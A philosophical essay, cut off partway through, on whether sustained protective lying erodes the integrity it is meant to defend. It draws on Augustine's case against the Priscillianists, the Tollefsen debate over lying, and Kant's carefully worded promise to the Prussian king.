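# Whether Lying to Protect One's Values Damages the Integrity It Is Meant to Defend

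## What the objection says and what could be lost

People who live under a government, church or employer that punishes certain convictions have often lied about what they believe. An old objection is that such lying, if kept up, spoils the character or convictions the liar set out to protect. Defenders reply that a person with a good enough reason can deceive for years and keep both. The dispute is mostly philosophical, but parts of it depend on what happens to people who hide what they think, which historians and psychologists can study.

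In a simple case, an official works for a state with a compulsory doctrine, but has come to think the doctrine false and the policies built on it cruel. If the official's superiors find out, they will send the official to a re-education camp, where the staff try to make people believe the doctrine and sometimes succeed. One day a superior asks whether the official accepts the doctrine. The official can say no, stay silent, change the subject, or say yes.

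### Lying, deceiving and keeping quiet

Lying here means saying something one believes is false so that someone will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which requires that the speaker make a statement, believe it false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his Fascist interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about the hiding place.

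To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. Deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Deception also doesn't require words. The official who hangs the leader's portrait over the desk deceives any visitor who draws the intended conclusion. A true remark can deceive too. The official might answer the superior's question with "I have taught the doctrine to two hundred recruits", and deceives the superior if the superior takes this as a yes, as the official intended.

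Reticence is withholding what one thinks without asserting anything false. Some writers would count it as lying too. The poet Adrienne Rich wrote in a 1975 essay, excerpted in The Marginalian (2014), that "Lying is done with words, and also with silence." The narrower definition of lying is more useful here because the dispute is partly about whether the official who keeps quiet is any better off than the official who says yes, and counting both as lying would settle this in advance. Silence can still assert something, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Californian case in which a prospective juror failed to raise his hand in response to questions. The court took his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, if the chair of a meeting asks everyone who disagrees to raise a hand, an official who keeps still is stating that they don't disagree.

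Forced declarations also may not be lies. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, whom the same entry discusses, holds that a liar must think they are in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. When a totalitarian state makes people recite slogans that neither the speakers nor the listeners believe, Saul finds it "somewhat reasonable" to deny that the slogans are genuine lies, though she calls the case tricky. The official's yes is different because the superior wants to know the truth and the official wants the superior to believe something false.

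Protective deception is deception a person uses to stop someone with power over them from punishing them for a value they hold, or from suppressing or changing that value. The official's yes is protective deception if it works, and so is the portrait.

### What integrity is

"Integrity" comes from a Latin word for something untouched or whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, ordinary talk about integrity rests on two intuitions. The first is that integrity is a relation a person has to themselves, in which their parts fit together. The second is that it has something to do with acting morally. Most accounts capture one intuition at the expense of the other.

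Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, starts from the human ability to step back from one's own desires and reflect on them. A person who notices a desire can identify with it, which makes it something they really want, or can treat it as an outlaw and try to stop it from having any effect. Frankfurt imagines a father who feels a sudden, inexplicable urge to kill his beloved son. The urge is real, but the father doesn't want to kill his son, and Frankfurt thinks the urge gives him no reason at all to do it. A person is wholehearted when they act on a desire they want to be moved by and have no conflicting desire to resist it. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to go on wanting it, feels that neglecting it is a lapse, and tries to revive the desire if it starts to fade.

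One common account equates integrity with wholeheartedness, though Frankfurt did not offer wholeheartedness as a definition of integrity. By that standard, the lying official may still have integrity. If the official wants to say yes, wants to act from the wish to protect the conviction, and has no second thoughts, the official is not divided.

But people whom nobody would call models of integrity can also have this inner unity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a used-car salesman who wholeheartedly wants to sell cars for as much money as possible and will lie blatantly to get a deal. His desires fit together as well as anyone's. Frankfurt might not have minded the example much. He calls the unity he describes "purely structural", and Metapsychology's review of his book *The Reasons of Love* reports his view that a "dreadfully and irredeemably wicked" person can still love,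 and can even love themselves. So inner unity is not enough for integrity, at least if integrity is supposed to be admirable.

A second difficulty matters more for the official. Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference how a person came to be in harmony, even if it happened through causes outside their control or by chance. Suppose the camp works and the official comes out wholeheartedly attached to the doctrine. The official is now at least as unified as before. So the official was lying to protect more than unity.

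Others doubt that unity is the right ideal. In *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Christian Golden objects that the ideal of wholeheartedness treats ambivalence and inner conflict as defects. Golden proposes humility instead, as an ideal for a self that is multiple and precarious and that learns from unsettling encounters. This seems right about at least some liars. An official who says yes and feels sick about it may have kept something that an untroubled liar has lost.

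Bernard Williams understood integrity in terms of a person's commitments. Some of these, which he called ground projects, are so central that without them a person would lose their sense of who they are and why they should go on at all. To act with integrity is to act from these projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* stresses that he meant wholeness, not honesty. He was arguing against utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most well-being. In his best-known example against it, George, a chemist with a family to support and a deep commitment to pacifism, has the chance to take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams argued that a theory which treats George's pacifism as one more entry in the calculation fails to account for what makes an action George's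 own, and reduces him to a channel for other people's projects. He did not argue that George must refuse.

This account can be used both to defend and to criticize the official. If rejecting the doctrine is the central commitment of the official's life, the lie is an act of loyalty to that commitment. But the official also spends the working day carrying out the doctrine's policies in order to stay in a position to reject them privately, and someone who does that begins to look a lot like a channel for those policies.

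Christine Korsgaard gives integrity a larger role. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end, and that people can do this only by acting on principles, since otherwise their strongest impulse moves them. Integrity is then a precondition of being an agent rather than an extra excellence that some agents have. She had already tied the goodness of an action to whether the person chooses it in a way that unifies them in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999). Unity comes in degrees on this view, so a person can act badly and still act, just as a badly built house is still a house.

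Korsgaard borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman plans to make a fortune and give it away, but expects to have lost his ideals by the time he has the money. So he has his wife promise to make sure it is given away even if he protests. Korsgaard objects that he treats his future self as a stranger. In her view, he should act on a principle that his later self would also endorse on reflection, and then risk trusting that self.

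The official who lies to stay out of the camp is guarding against other people, not against a future self. But an official who suspects that years of agreeing will weaken the conviction, and who keeps a hidden diary as a reminder, is in something like the nobleman's position. It seems harsh to call this a failure of integrity when the pressure is real. The argument for calling it one is also open to doubt. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, discusses a mother from Frankfurt's work who decides that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, then finds she can't. She acts on a desire she identifies with, to keep this child now, and not on any general principle, and it is hard to see why that makes her any less an agent.

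The last account, in Raja Halwani's *The Virtue of Integrity* (2021), treats integrity as a virtue that requires more than consistency. A person's actions must fit their values, the values must be moral or at least stay within moral limits, and the person must act *from* them. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong, but avoids it only to look cool, fails the last test. Williams had argued that integrity is not a virtue because, unlike generosity, it has no motive of its own. Halwani replies that its function is to review and maintain the fit between a virtuous person's life and their values. The car salesman fails on this account because of what he values. The official's case is less clear, because two moral values conflict and Halwani says that giving way to one of them doesn't imply a lack of integrity. But Damian Cox, Marguerite La Caze and Michael Levine, as reported in the encyclopedia's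 entry on integrity, include mendacity, hypocrisy and self-deception among the traits that defeat the virtue. A single lie to a superior is not mendacity, though twenty years of lies might be.

### The four claims

According to the erosion objection, sustained protective deception damages the integrity or the values the deceiver wants to defend. The objection covers four different claims, and people who raise it don't always say which one they mean.

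The constitutive claim is that the lie is itself a loss of integrity, whatever its consequences. Its best-known support comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that liars wrong themselves. The habituation claim is that repeated lying gradually makes a person a liar, or makes the pretended values real. It draws on Aristotle's idea that people form their characters by what they repeatedly do. The self-knowledge claim is that someone who pretends well loses the evidence that they are only pretending. Rich's essay comes close to this, since her liar ends up estranged from herself as well as from her friends. The avowal claim is that holding a value fully includes being ready to stand by it before others. Cheshire Calhoun's account of integrity as standing for something supports this claim.

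The habituation and self-knowledge claims are about causes, so they could be true of one official and false of another, and evidence about real people counts directly for or against them. The constitutive and avowal claims are about what integrity is, or what it is to hold a value. No study of how lying affects people could refute them, although a historical case can make them look more or less plausible.

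It also matters what the lying damages, which could be the concealed value (here, the official's rejection of the doctrine), the official's honesty, or the official's unity as a person. Any of these can suffer while the others survive. After twenty years, an official might reject the doctrine as firmly as ever but lie to everyone about everything. Another might stay scrupulously truthful with family and friends but notice that the doctrine no longer seems so bad. A third might keep both the conviction and the honesty, but only by becoming one person at the office and another at home. Evidence that lying made somebody less honest is therefore not evidence that they lost the value they were lying to protect.

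The objection is strongest when honesty is among the values the person is defending, because that separation then fails. An official who rejects the doctrine because it is cruel can say yes without doing anything cruel, but one who rejects it because it forces everybody to live by falsehoods adds another falsehood with every yes. Whether the lie betrays the official's value still depends on what that value is. Each lie breaches a commitment never to lie. But if the official wants a country where people can safely tell the truth, a lie that keeps them in a position to help bring that about might serve the value, even though it adds to the falsehoods they object to.

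### Telling whether someone still holds a value

To compare one concealer with another, it helps to have a list of what to look for. Six marks of holding a value will do:

1. Endorsing it: the person thinks the value right and wants to go on having it.
2. Acting on it unobserved, when there is nobody to impress or to fear.
3. Feeling its breach: acting against the value registers as a lapse, even when the person thinks they had to do it.
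4. Knowing that one holds it.
5. Being ready to avow it.
6. Keeping its content over time, so that what the person holds at the end is recognisably what they began with.

These marks are a device for comparing cases, not a theory of what valuing is. The first, third and sixth draw mostly on Frankfurt's description of caring, and the second on Halwani's point about acting from one's values. The fifth is the most open to dispute. If only actual avowals counted, anyone hiding their values would do badly on it, and Halwani thinks that people of integrity need not explicitly avow their moral values at all. The fifth mark is therefore readiness to avow them, such as whether the official would say no if the camp closed or if another person's life depended on it. A person can also meet some marks and not others. For example, someone may feel every breach of a value keenly but no longer be able to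 say exactly what that value is.

### Compared with what?

Suppose that after ten years of saying yes, the official finds the doctrine less objectionable than before. How far this supports the objection depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the official had said no, the camp staff might have replaced the conviction within a year. Or the official might have held out and kept the value intact, but lost a career, a family or a life. Some people's convictions also fade over ten years with nobody threatening them, as the Russian nobleman expected. The damage that lying does has to be compared with the harm that open refusal or a forced change of values would have done to the same person. This is the baseline problem, and it has no clean solution because nobody can live both lives. A historian can at best look for people in similar positions who chose differently.

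Judgments of a person's integrity depend on what the person is compared with. The composer Dmitri Shostakovich worked under Stalin and, on one reading, coded anti-Stalinist irony into his music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Stewart Sutherland for the idea that Shostakovich showed at least as much integrity as more consistent composers who worked in easier circumstances. According to the entry, it is better to say that he showed considerable strength of character but made many compromises, which affected his integrity as an artist. Sutherland compares him with what could be expected of someone in his place, while the entry compares his music with what it might otherwise have been.

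The comparison matters most for the habituation and self-knowledge claims, which are about harm that lying causes. A defender of the constitutive claim can grant that lying was the official's least bad option and still insist that the official lost something by it. Williams's work gives this some support, although he was not writing about lies. He held that people can rightly feel anguish over an act even when it was the best one open to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat and is tormented by it afterwards. Telling him not to give it a second thought would be the wrong response, even if he saved as many people as anyone could have.

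## Augustine and the Priscillianists: lying to hide a faith

Around 420 Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, answered a letter from Consentius, a learned Christian on one of the Balearic Islands. Consentius wanted to root out the Priscillianists, a sect named after a Spanish bishop whom the Roman authorities had executed in the 380s. They were hard to find because they told anyone who asked that they were ordinary Catholics. Some Catholics therefore proposed pretending to be Priscillianists to win the sect's confidence and expose its members. In *To Consentius, Against Lying*, Augustine rejected both the sect's lies and the plan to expose its members by lying.

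A monk named Fronto had already tried something like the plan. *Sheep in Wolves' Clothing* (Van Dam, 1986) describes how he used Consentius's writings to pose as a heretic in northern Spain. The people he accused, including some local clerics, insisted that they were orthodox and finally "proved" it (the quotation marks are Van Dam's). Fronto never mentioned Priscillianism in his own deposition; Consentius applied that label to the affair. Consentius also wrote one of his books in the guise of a heretic, which, as Van Dam points out, undermines modern attempts to sort anonymous texts into Priscillianist and anti-Priscillianist. So this case is much better evidence about the arguments over religious lying than about what lying did to the Priscillianists. Even the account of their doctrine comes from an opponent who relied on what Consentius had sent him.

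According to Augustine, the Priscillianists taught that believers must hold the truth in their hearts but may lie to outsiders. They cited a psalm that praises the person who "speaks the truth in his heart". They also cited Paul's instruction to speak the truth to one's neighbour, "for we are members one of another", and took "neighbour" to mean a fellow believer. A book by Dictinius, a bishop who had once belonged to the sect, collected examples of lying from the Bible. This very simple defence of protective deception limits the duty to be truthful to the community and locates faith in the heart, where a persecutor can't reach it.

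Augustine defined a lie as "a false signification with will of deceiving". This is slightly wider than the definition used so far, because a person can signify something without stating it. But he didn't think people had to reveal everything. He argued that Abraham told no lie when he called his wife Sarah his sister, because she was his father's daughter, so Abraham had hidden a truth without saying anything false. In *On Lying*, Augustine praised Firmus, a bishop who was hiding a man from the emperor's officers. Firmus told them he would neither lie nor betray the man, and he held to this under torture.

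### Augustine's arguments

Augustine argued that if the Priscillianists were right, the martyrs had been foolish, because they could have denied being Christians, kept their lives and their faith, and saved their persecutors from committing murder. This was awkward for the Priscillianists, who honoured martyrs of their own. But people may be permitted to lie to stay alive without being obliged to, and one can admire a martyr for doing more than duty required. A reviewer in the online journal Public Discourse adds to the argument a duty to preserve innocent lives, including one's own, and says that if lying is permissible, martyrs who refused to lie seem to have failed in that duty. This follows only if the duty requires people to use every permissible means of preserving life, whatever else they care about.

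It is also doubtful that the martyrs died to avoid lying. Augustine quotes Paul, who says that people believe with the heart, but "with the mouth confession is made unto salvation". A Christian who stays silent before a judge hasn't lied, but hasn't confessed the faith either. In *Lying and Equivocation* (Newman Reader), the nineteenth-century cardinal John Henry Newman notes that silence is a mortal sin for a Catholic who has a duty to profess the faith. The martyrs were keeping a duty to avow their faith, which silence can break as easily as lying. Their example therefore supports the avowal claim more than the constitutive claim.

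Augustine's next example is the apostle Peter, who denied knowing Jesus on the night of the arrest. Peter "held the truth within and uttered the lie without", and then wept bitterly. Augustine asks why Peter would have wept if inner belief were enough.

Peter clearly thought he had done something terrible, but it is less clear what. According to the Gospels, he promised never to disown Jesus, then disowned him out of fear a few hours later. He may have wept because he had deserted a friend. A Priscillianist whose whole congregation had agreed to deny everything would not have let anyone down in that way.

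Augustine's objection to lying about one's faith was never that the liar would stop believing. In the same example, he concedes that almost everyone who denied Christ before persecutors still "held in their heart what they believed of Him". In his view they kept their belief but lost their salvation unless they repented. Peter kept at least two of the six marks, endorsement and the feeling of breach, and his tears are the evidence for the second.

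Augustine's more general argument is that the tongue says nothing the mind hasn't first decided on, so the mind can't disown a lie. The Priscillianists spoke as if believers could lie aloud to their enemies while their minds stayed loyal. Augustine imagines a Priscillianist woman who offers to betray the sect's hiding places if a Catholic man will sleep with her. Nobody would excuse the man on the grounds that he had sinned only with his body.

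This seems right as a point about responsibility, since a protective lie is something the whole person does. Augustine goes further and claims that the lie also damages the liar. He says that some lies do no harm to those who believe them, but that even then the wish to deceive "is hurtful to him that tells it". This is the constitutive claim, and his support for it is mostly theological: God's law is truth, every lie is contrary to truth, and so no lie can be just. Without the theology, only the comparison with adultery remains, and it supports the claim only for someone who already thinks that lying, like adultery, is wrong whatever its purpose.

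Augustine thought the plan to infiltrate the sect was worse than what the Priscillianists were doing. A Priscillianist who poses as a Catholic lies about himself but says true things about God, and anyone he fools is still a Catholic. But a Catholic who poses as a Priscillianist has to praise doctrines he thinks blasphemous, such as that the soul is a part of God, and a wavering listener may come to believe them. Even if the plan worked, the converts would be "but half corrected", because they would still accept the sect's teaching that it is right to lie on behalf of the truth, and the Catholics who converted them would have adopted it too.

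The harm to listeners is a consequence of lying, so it has no bearing on the constitutive claim. The point about a shared teaching does concern integrity, but its force depends on what the Catholics were defending. If they objected only to the sect's beliefs about God and the soul, they could agree with it about lying and give nothing up. But Augustine thought truthfulness was part of the faith, and on that view the infiltrators would have abandoned some of what they set out to protect.

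Augustine also asks how a convert could ever trust the people who had lied to catch him. They could tell him that they had lied only for that purpose, but he would wonder whether they were still lying. Soon every brother would have reason to suspect every other. Captured Priscillianists would also have a new excuse, since they could say they had only been testing people, as prudent Catholics had taught them to.

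A reader with none of Augustine's theology can accept this argument, and I suspect many would find it the most convincing of them.

This argument applies only to people whose policy of lying is known, though, and it doesn't address their inner life. They may have kept all their convictions. It also has less force against people who lie only to persecutors, since their friends know when to expect the truth.

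Near the end, Augustine admits one case moves him. A dangerously ill man asks whether his only son is alive, and the news that the son is dead would probably kill him. Augustine still refuses to allow a lie, partly because he thinks permission would spread "little by little" until it covered perjury. He complains that learned men were already drawing up rules for when perjury is a duty. His argument is mainly about how rules loosen. Although it resembles the habituation claim, it gives little reason to think that a person who tells one kind of lie will go on to tell others.

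### The Christians who allowed untruths

Other early Christian writers were more permissive. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, describes two traditions. One, which includes Augustine and later Kant, forbids all lies. The other allows some untruths. MacIntyre says that Clement of Alexandria and some other Greek theologians in this second tradition accepted untruths to protect the Christian community from persecutors' questions.

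In *The Stromata*, Clement of Alexandria says that the ideal Christian speaks the truth, but may now and then mislead people "medicinally", or even tell them something false, as a doctor might for a patient's good. His example is Paul, who had Timothy circumcised so as not to drive away Jewish listeners, although Paul thought circumcision worthless. But Clement adds that such a person acts only for his neighbours' benefit, does not let the danger that threatens the just lead him to dissemble, and is never even willing to lie in words. Clement's exception might cover a lie told to save a congregation, but it hardly covers someone who lies from fear of what persecutors will do to him.

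Hilary of Poitiers was blunter. According to an introduction to his works on Clerus, he thought lies were often necessary, for instance to mislead an assassin looking for his victim, and that what matters is whether the lie injures someone. Newman lists self-defence, charity and zeal for God's honour among the causes that the Greek Fathers accepted. He also says that all the writers who allowed untruths considered such causes extreme, rare, or at least special. That seriously limits how far these writers can be used to defend sustained deception. The Priscillianists lied about their religion whenever outsiders asked, and a permission for emergencies doesn't obviously cover that.

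Newman also gives examples of Christians who misled people without saying anything false. When the emperor Julian's men were pursuing Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, along the Nile, Athanasius turned his boat round and went to meet them. They asked whether anyone had seen him, and his followers answered truthfully that he was close by, so the pursuers hurried on. Early Christians who wanted to hide the doctrine of the Trinity could likewise say that they worshipped one God and no other.

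MacIntyre thinks the two traditions disagree about what is wrong with a lie. In the permissive tradition, a lie is wrong because it damages the trust that relationships need, and sometimes that damage is smaller than the harm the lie prevents. In the strict tradition, a lie is an offence against truth, whatever its consequences. This explains why Augustine couldn't base his argument on the suspicious convert. If loss of trust were the whole problem, a lie to a persecutor who deserves no trust and will never find out would be nearly harmless.

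### Tollefsen's integrity approach

Christopher Tollefsen, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, tried to defend the strict view without depending on Augustine's theology during a 2011 dispute about Live Action, an American anti-abortion group led by Lila Rose. Emily Esfahani Smith's *Ends vs. Means* (2011) describes how the group's agents posed as a pimp and a prostitute at a New Jersey clinic run by Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and secretly taped a member of staff. The agents were closer to Consentius's infiltrators than to people practicing protective deception, because they weren't hiding their convictions from anyone with power over them. But Tollefsen objected to false assertion as such, so if his argument succeeds, it applies equally to the Priscillianists.

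Tollefsen's argument, in Public Discourse (2011), begins with a stranger who asks the way to a theatre. An honest answer tells the stranger where the theatre is and also reveals what the speaker believes. In a lie, the "outer" person says something the "inner" person does not believe. Tollefsen thinks this division is itself damage to the liar's integrity, and also damages community, which depends on people revealing themselves to each other.

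Tollefsen next tries to rule out exceptions. He holds that integrity is a basic good, something worth having for its own sake, and that it is always wrong to damage such a good intentionally. A person who uses force against an attacker may accept the attacker's death as a side effect without intending it. But a liar can't treat self-division as a side effect, because asserting what one doesn't believe is itself dividing oneself. Tollefsen also rejects the defense that a life is worth more than a little integrity. He says the two have no common measure, and that if they did, and life were worth more, people ought to renounce their faith to stay alive.

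Christopher Kaczor, replying in Public Discourse (2011), pointed out that some Christian writers, including John Cassian and John Chrysostom, allowed lies to save lives. He also thought Live Action could have deceived the clinic without lying if its agent had said "Let's say I was a pimp" and let the staff draw their own conclusions. He objected that Tollefsen's principles would condemn police stings, spying and the infiltration of terrorist cells. Tollefsen largely accepted this last point, but replied that Augustine wrote against infiltration too and that unwelcome consequences are not arguments against a principle.

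The political philosopher Hadley Arkes raised a different objection, which Tollefsen reports in a third Public Discourse essay. Arkes argued that just as murder is unjustified killing, lying may be unjustified false assertion, so people in Amsterdam who told the Nazis they were hiding no Jews did nothing wrong. Tollefsen answers that the rule against adultery doesn't forbid only unjustified adultery, and that lying is wrong partly because of what it does to the liar, even when the person deceived has no right to the truth. He thinks the householder should refuse to answer, tell the Nazi that his mission is wicked, and, if the Jews are found, try to go with them. He admits that a search would probably follow. If every householder always refused to answer, a refusal would reveal nothing, but if only one refuses, neither he nor the people he is hiding have that protection.

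The division Tollefsen describes may not damage integrity. A reviewer in Public Discourse who finds his case powerful explains integrity as harmony between a person's judgments, choices, actions and emotions. But a Priscillianist has this harmony if he judges that he ought to deny his faith, chooses to deny it, does so and feels no regret. The only mismatch is between what he believes and what he says. That mismatch is a loss of integrity only if a person's assertions ought to express their beliefs even to a persecutor, which the permissive tradition denies.

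The same reviewer considers the argument that if people may give up a kidney to save a life, they may also give up a little psychological unity. The reviewer replies that a kidney donor remains healthy, whereas a liar intentionally undermines integrity itself. But a person who tells one lie to a persecutor also seems to have plenty of integrity left, and it isn't clear why the lie should be more like donating a heart than a kidney.

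### Acting, disguise and feints

If presenting a false outer self damages integrity, then actors, spies in disguise and generals who stage a false attack all seem to damage theirs. Tollefsen answers that most of them assert nothing. An actor who says on stage that the building is on fire isn't telling the audience anything, although he would be lying if he stopped the play and shouted it at them. In war, as in poker, everyone knows that moves may mislead, so a feint is not an assertion, although an offer of a truce is. Leaving the lights on while away from home deprives burglars of evidence that the house is empty, without telling them that it is occupied.

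He doesn't extend this to Live Action's costumes. He says the agents dressed as a pimp and a prostitute to convey information about who they were, and so lied with their clothes as well as their words. It is hard to see why the lights are different, since in both cases someone arranges appearances to lead an observer to a false conclusion, and neither observer has to think that anyone is telling them anything.

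The theologian Janet Smith makes a similar point in *Why Tollefsen and Pruss are Wrong about Lying*, published in First Things. Tollefsen and his co-author Alexander Pruss had said that soldiers who put up an empty tent to mislead the enemy assert nothing. Smith replies that the tent signifies that someone is inside, and that Thomas Aquinas, whom they claim as an ally, counted false signs of every kind as lies. She asks what they would say about false passports. She also finds no concern about inner division in Aquinas's general account of lying and thinks the idea sounds more like Kant. Tollefsen disagrees, and in *Lying and Christian Ethics* he finds a concern with integrity in Aquinas that Augustine had only hinted at.

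The comparison with war could also help the Priscillianists more than Tollefsen would like. Once Catholics knew that the sect permitted lies to outsiders, they had good reason to discount a suspect's denial, much as a general discounts the enemy's movements. Tollefsen could reply that a sincere interrogator is still asking for the truth, and that both sides know it. That seems correct, but it means that whether a statement is an assertion depends on more than whether the listener expects honesty.

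A larger difficulty is that deception without false assertions can divide a life more than a lie does. Suppose one Priscillianist attends Catholic services for thirty years, keeps Catholic books on the shelf and answers every awkward question with a carefully chosen truth. Another lives openly among friends and lies once, to an official at the door. If kneeling and keeping books are not assertions, only the second has damaged their integrity in the way Tollefsen describes, although the first has spent far more of life with their inner and outer selves apart. Tollefsen could count the first believer's conduct as assertion, as he does with the costumes, but then he would have to explain again why the lights and the tent are innocent. His evidence for the value of integrity makes this harder, because he appeals to the resentment people feel when ideological pressure stops them from speaking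 freely. People forced into silence feel that resentment too, and he thinks silence is often permissible.

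## Kant's promise to the king of Prussia

Immanuel Kant held that every lie violates a duty the liar owes to himself, and unlike Augustine he did not base this on God's law. In 1794, aged seventy, he made his king a promise that he meant to keep only while the king lived, and he thought his wording made this honest.

Kant taught philosophy at Königsberg in Prussia. Frederick the Great, who died in 1786, had been contemptuous of religion, but his successor Frederick William II and the minister Johann Christoph Wöllner wanted to defend it against the Enlightenment. When the Berlin censors banned part of a book Kant was writing on religion, he got approval for the manuscript from the philosophy faculty at Jena, outside Prussia, and published the book in 1793. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel* (2004), the book's attack on the need for an established church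 outraged the king.

On 1 October 1794 Wöllner wrote to Kant in the king's name, threatening "unpleasant measures" if he wrote on religion again. *Kant and the King* (Sorensen and Proops, 2024) quotes a draft of the reply Kant wrote eleven days later. In it he says that his surest course, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", is to give up all public lectures and publications on religion, and he adds, "I hereby promise this." His friends were relieved because they thought only a plain promise would save his post.

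The king died in November 1797. The next year Kant published *The Conflict of the Faculties*, which defends the right of philosophers to examine any doctrine, including the theologians'. In the preface he described the promise and printed a version of his letter. He explained in a note that he had chosen the phrase about being a loyal subject "most carefully", to give up his freedom only while this king lived. The new government took no action against him.

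Kant's deception was narrower than the Priscillianists'. His opinions on religion were already in print, and he concealed only his plan to return to the subject. But honesty was itself one of his values, and he defended about as strict a form of it as any philosopher has. Most people who conceal something to protect their values can say that they broke one commitment to keep another, but Kant's theory ruled out that defense, so he had to maintain that he hadn't lied.

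### Why a lie wrongs the liar

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. Kant tests this against the categorical imperative, his name for a moral command that binds people whatever they happen to want. One of its several forms, the Formula of Universal Law, requires people to act only on a policy that they could also will everyone to follow. If everyone short of cash made false promises, lenders would laugh at them and such promises would no longer get anyone a loan, so the borrower relies on other people keeping a rule that he is breaking.

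The Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard (1986) explains in *The Right to Lie* that when a borrower falsely promises to repay a loan, the lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, because he thinks he is making a loan. A lender who saw through the promise and handed over the money anyway would be giving it away and only pretending to accept the promise.

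Both arguments are about what a lie does to other people. On the Kantian view, as Korsgaard presents it in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, a lie is wrong because it violates the hearer's autonomy. But Kant also gave a different reason in the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In section 9, he calls lying the greatest violation of the duty people owe to themselves as moral beings. He says the natural purpose of speech is to communicate what the speaker thinks, and people who use it to convey the opposite turn their own powers against that purpose. In the translation MacIntyre quotes, the liar becomes "a mere deceptive appearance of a human being".

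This argument makes the constitutive claim without Augustine's theology, and it does not depend on harm. Kant says elsewhere in the book that anyone who derives a duty of truthfulness from the damage lies do has proved a duty of benevolence instead. If lying were wrong because of the damage, a harmless lie would be innocent and a useful one might be admirable. Kant accepts that a liar may be pursuing a good end, but thinks that pursuing it by lying is still an offence against one's own person. So the official who says yes to stay out of the camp could not answer the charge by showing that the lie had worked.

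Section 9 also covers lies people tell themselves. In one of Kant's examples, a man finds no belief in a divine judge in himself, but tells himself he believes because doing so can do no harm and might win him favour. Another man flatters himself that he reveres God's law when he only fears punishment. Kant thought these inner lies were worse than outward ones, and that untruthfulness towards others spreads from them. On the habituation claim, by contrast, what people say to others shapes what they become. Kant doesn't argue in this section that someone who lies to a censor will end up lying to himself.

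The argument from the purpose of speech is hard to accept. Langton (1992), in *Duty and Desolation*, points out that the argument makes lying wrong much as Kant thought masturbation was, as an unnatural use of oneself. Even if speech exists to communicate thoughts, it doesn't follow that using it for something else degrades the speaker. One could drop the appeal to natural purpose and say that liars pretend to stand behind their words. But that is close to the division Tollefsen described, and it raises the same question of why people must say what they think to someone who will use the answer to ruin them.

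Kant took up a version of this question in the same year. Benjamin Constant had attacked an unnamed German philosopher for saying it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is hiding in one's house. Constant thought people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Lie* that truthfulness in statements one can't avoid making is a duty to everyone. A lie to the murderer may not wrong him, but it wrongs "mankind generally", because it weakens the trust in declarations on which contracts and rights depend.

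Kant added that liars are responsible for whatever follows. Suppose the householder says the friend has gone out, not knowing that this is true, and the murderer then meets the friend in the street. Kant thinks the householder can justly be blamed for the death, whereas someone who tells the truth is blameless whatever happens. This is very hard to believe, since a true answer can lead to a death by bad luck just as easily. Korsgaard says it seems "grotesque" for someone who has told the murderer the truth to deny responsibility for the result.

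### What Kant allowed

Kant never thought that honest people had to say everything. In 1766 he wrote to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn that he was convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, but that he would never say anything he did not think. He made the same distinction in 1792 in a reply to Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied his work and had written to him in despair. She said that a "long drawn out lie" had cost her a friend's love. Kant answered that a lie is not innocent even if it is harmless, and that a dishonest person says what they know to be false, whereas a reticent person tells the truth but not all of it.

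Herbert's next letter suggests that she may not have said anything false, since it describes what she had done as "a sin of keeping something back". Langton argues that this makes no difference under the Formula of Humanity, because Herbert's friend was courting her under a false impression and had no chance to choose otherwise. Langton imagines getting a friend to help bake a cake without mentioning a plan to seduce the friend's boyfriend with it. The friend is used just as she would be if she had been lied to, though a lie would probably have made her suspicious.

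This seems right. If deception is wrong because of what it does to the person deceived, then misleading the king was as bad as lying to him, however Kant worded the promise. The wording could matter only if false assertion is wrong in some special way, as section 9 says it is. Kant's defence of his own conduct therefore depends on one of the weakest arguments in his ethics.

Kant had been more lenient in his lectures from the 1770s, which survive in students' notes. He said there that people who are always truthful often become victims of the wicked, and that when silence won't save me, "my lie is a weapon of defense". Korsgaard reports that he also allowed people to tell untruths to liars and bullies, unless they had specifically declared that their words would be true. He did not count these untruths as lies, because liars and bullies should not expect the truth. But in his reply to Constant,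 he insisted that a principle like the ban on lying can be defined more closely but can never have exceptions. MacIntyre concludes that the lectures are not reliable evidence of Kant's developed view.

The king's threat did not release Kant from his promise. Sorensen and Proops cite a 1784 course on natural law in which Kant said that a person who makes a promise under coercion is still ethically bound to keep it, although the coercer gains no legal claim. Whether Kant remained bound therefore depended on how he had worded the promise.

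### Whether the promise was a lie

According to Sorensen and Proops, every earlier scholar who gave a verdict accepted Kant's account. MacIntyre compares Kant to Athanasius on the Nile. The censors drew a conclusion Kant hadn't stated, and Kant thought the hearer is sometimes responsible for such a mistake. Bernard Williams agreed that Kant had only told a misleading truth, but thought this did him little credit and accused him of making a fetish of assertion.

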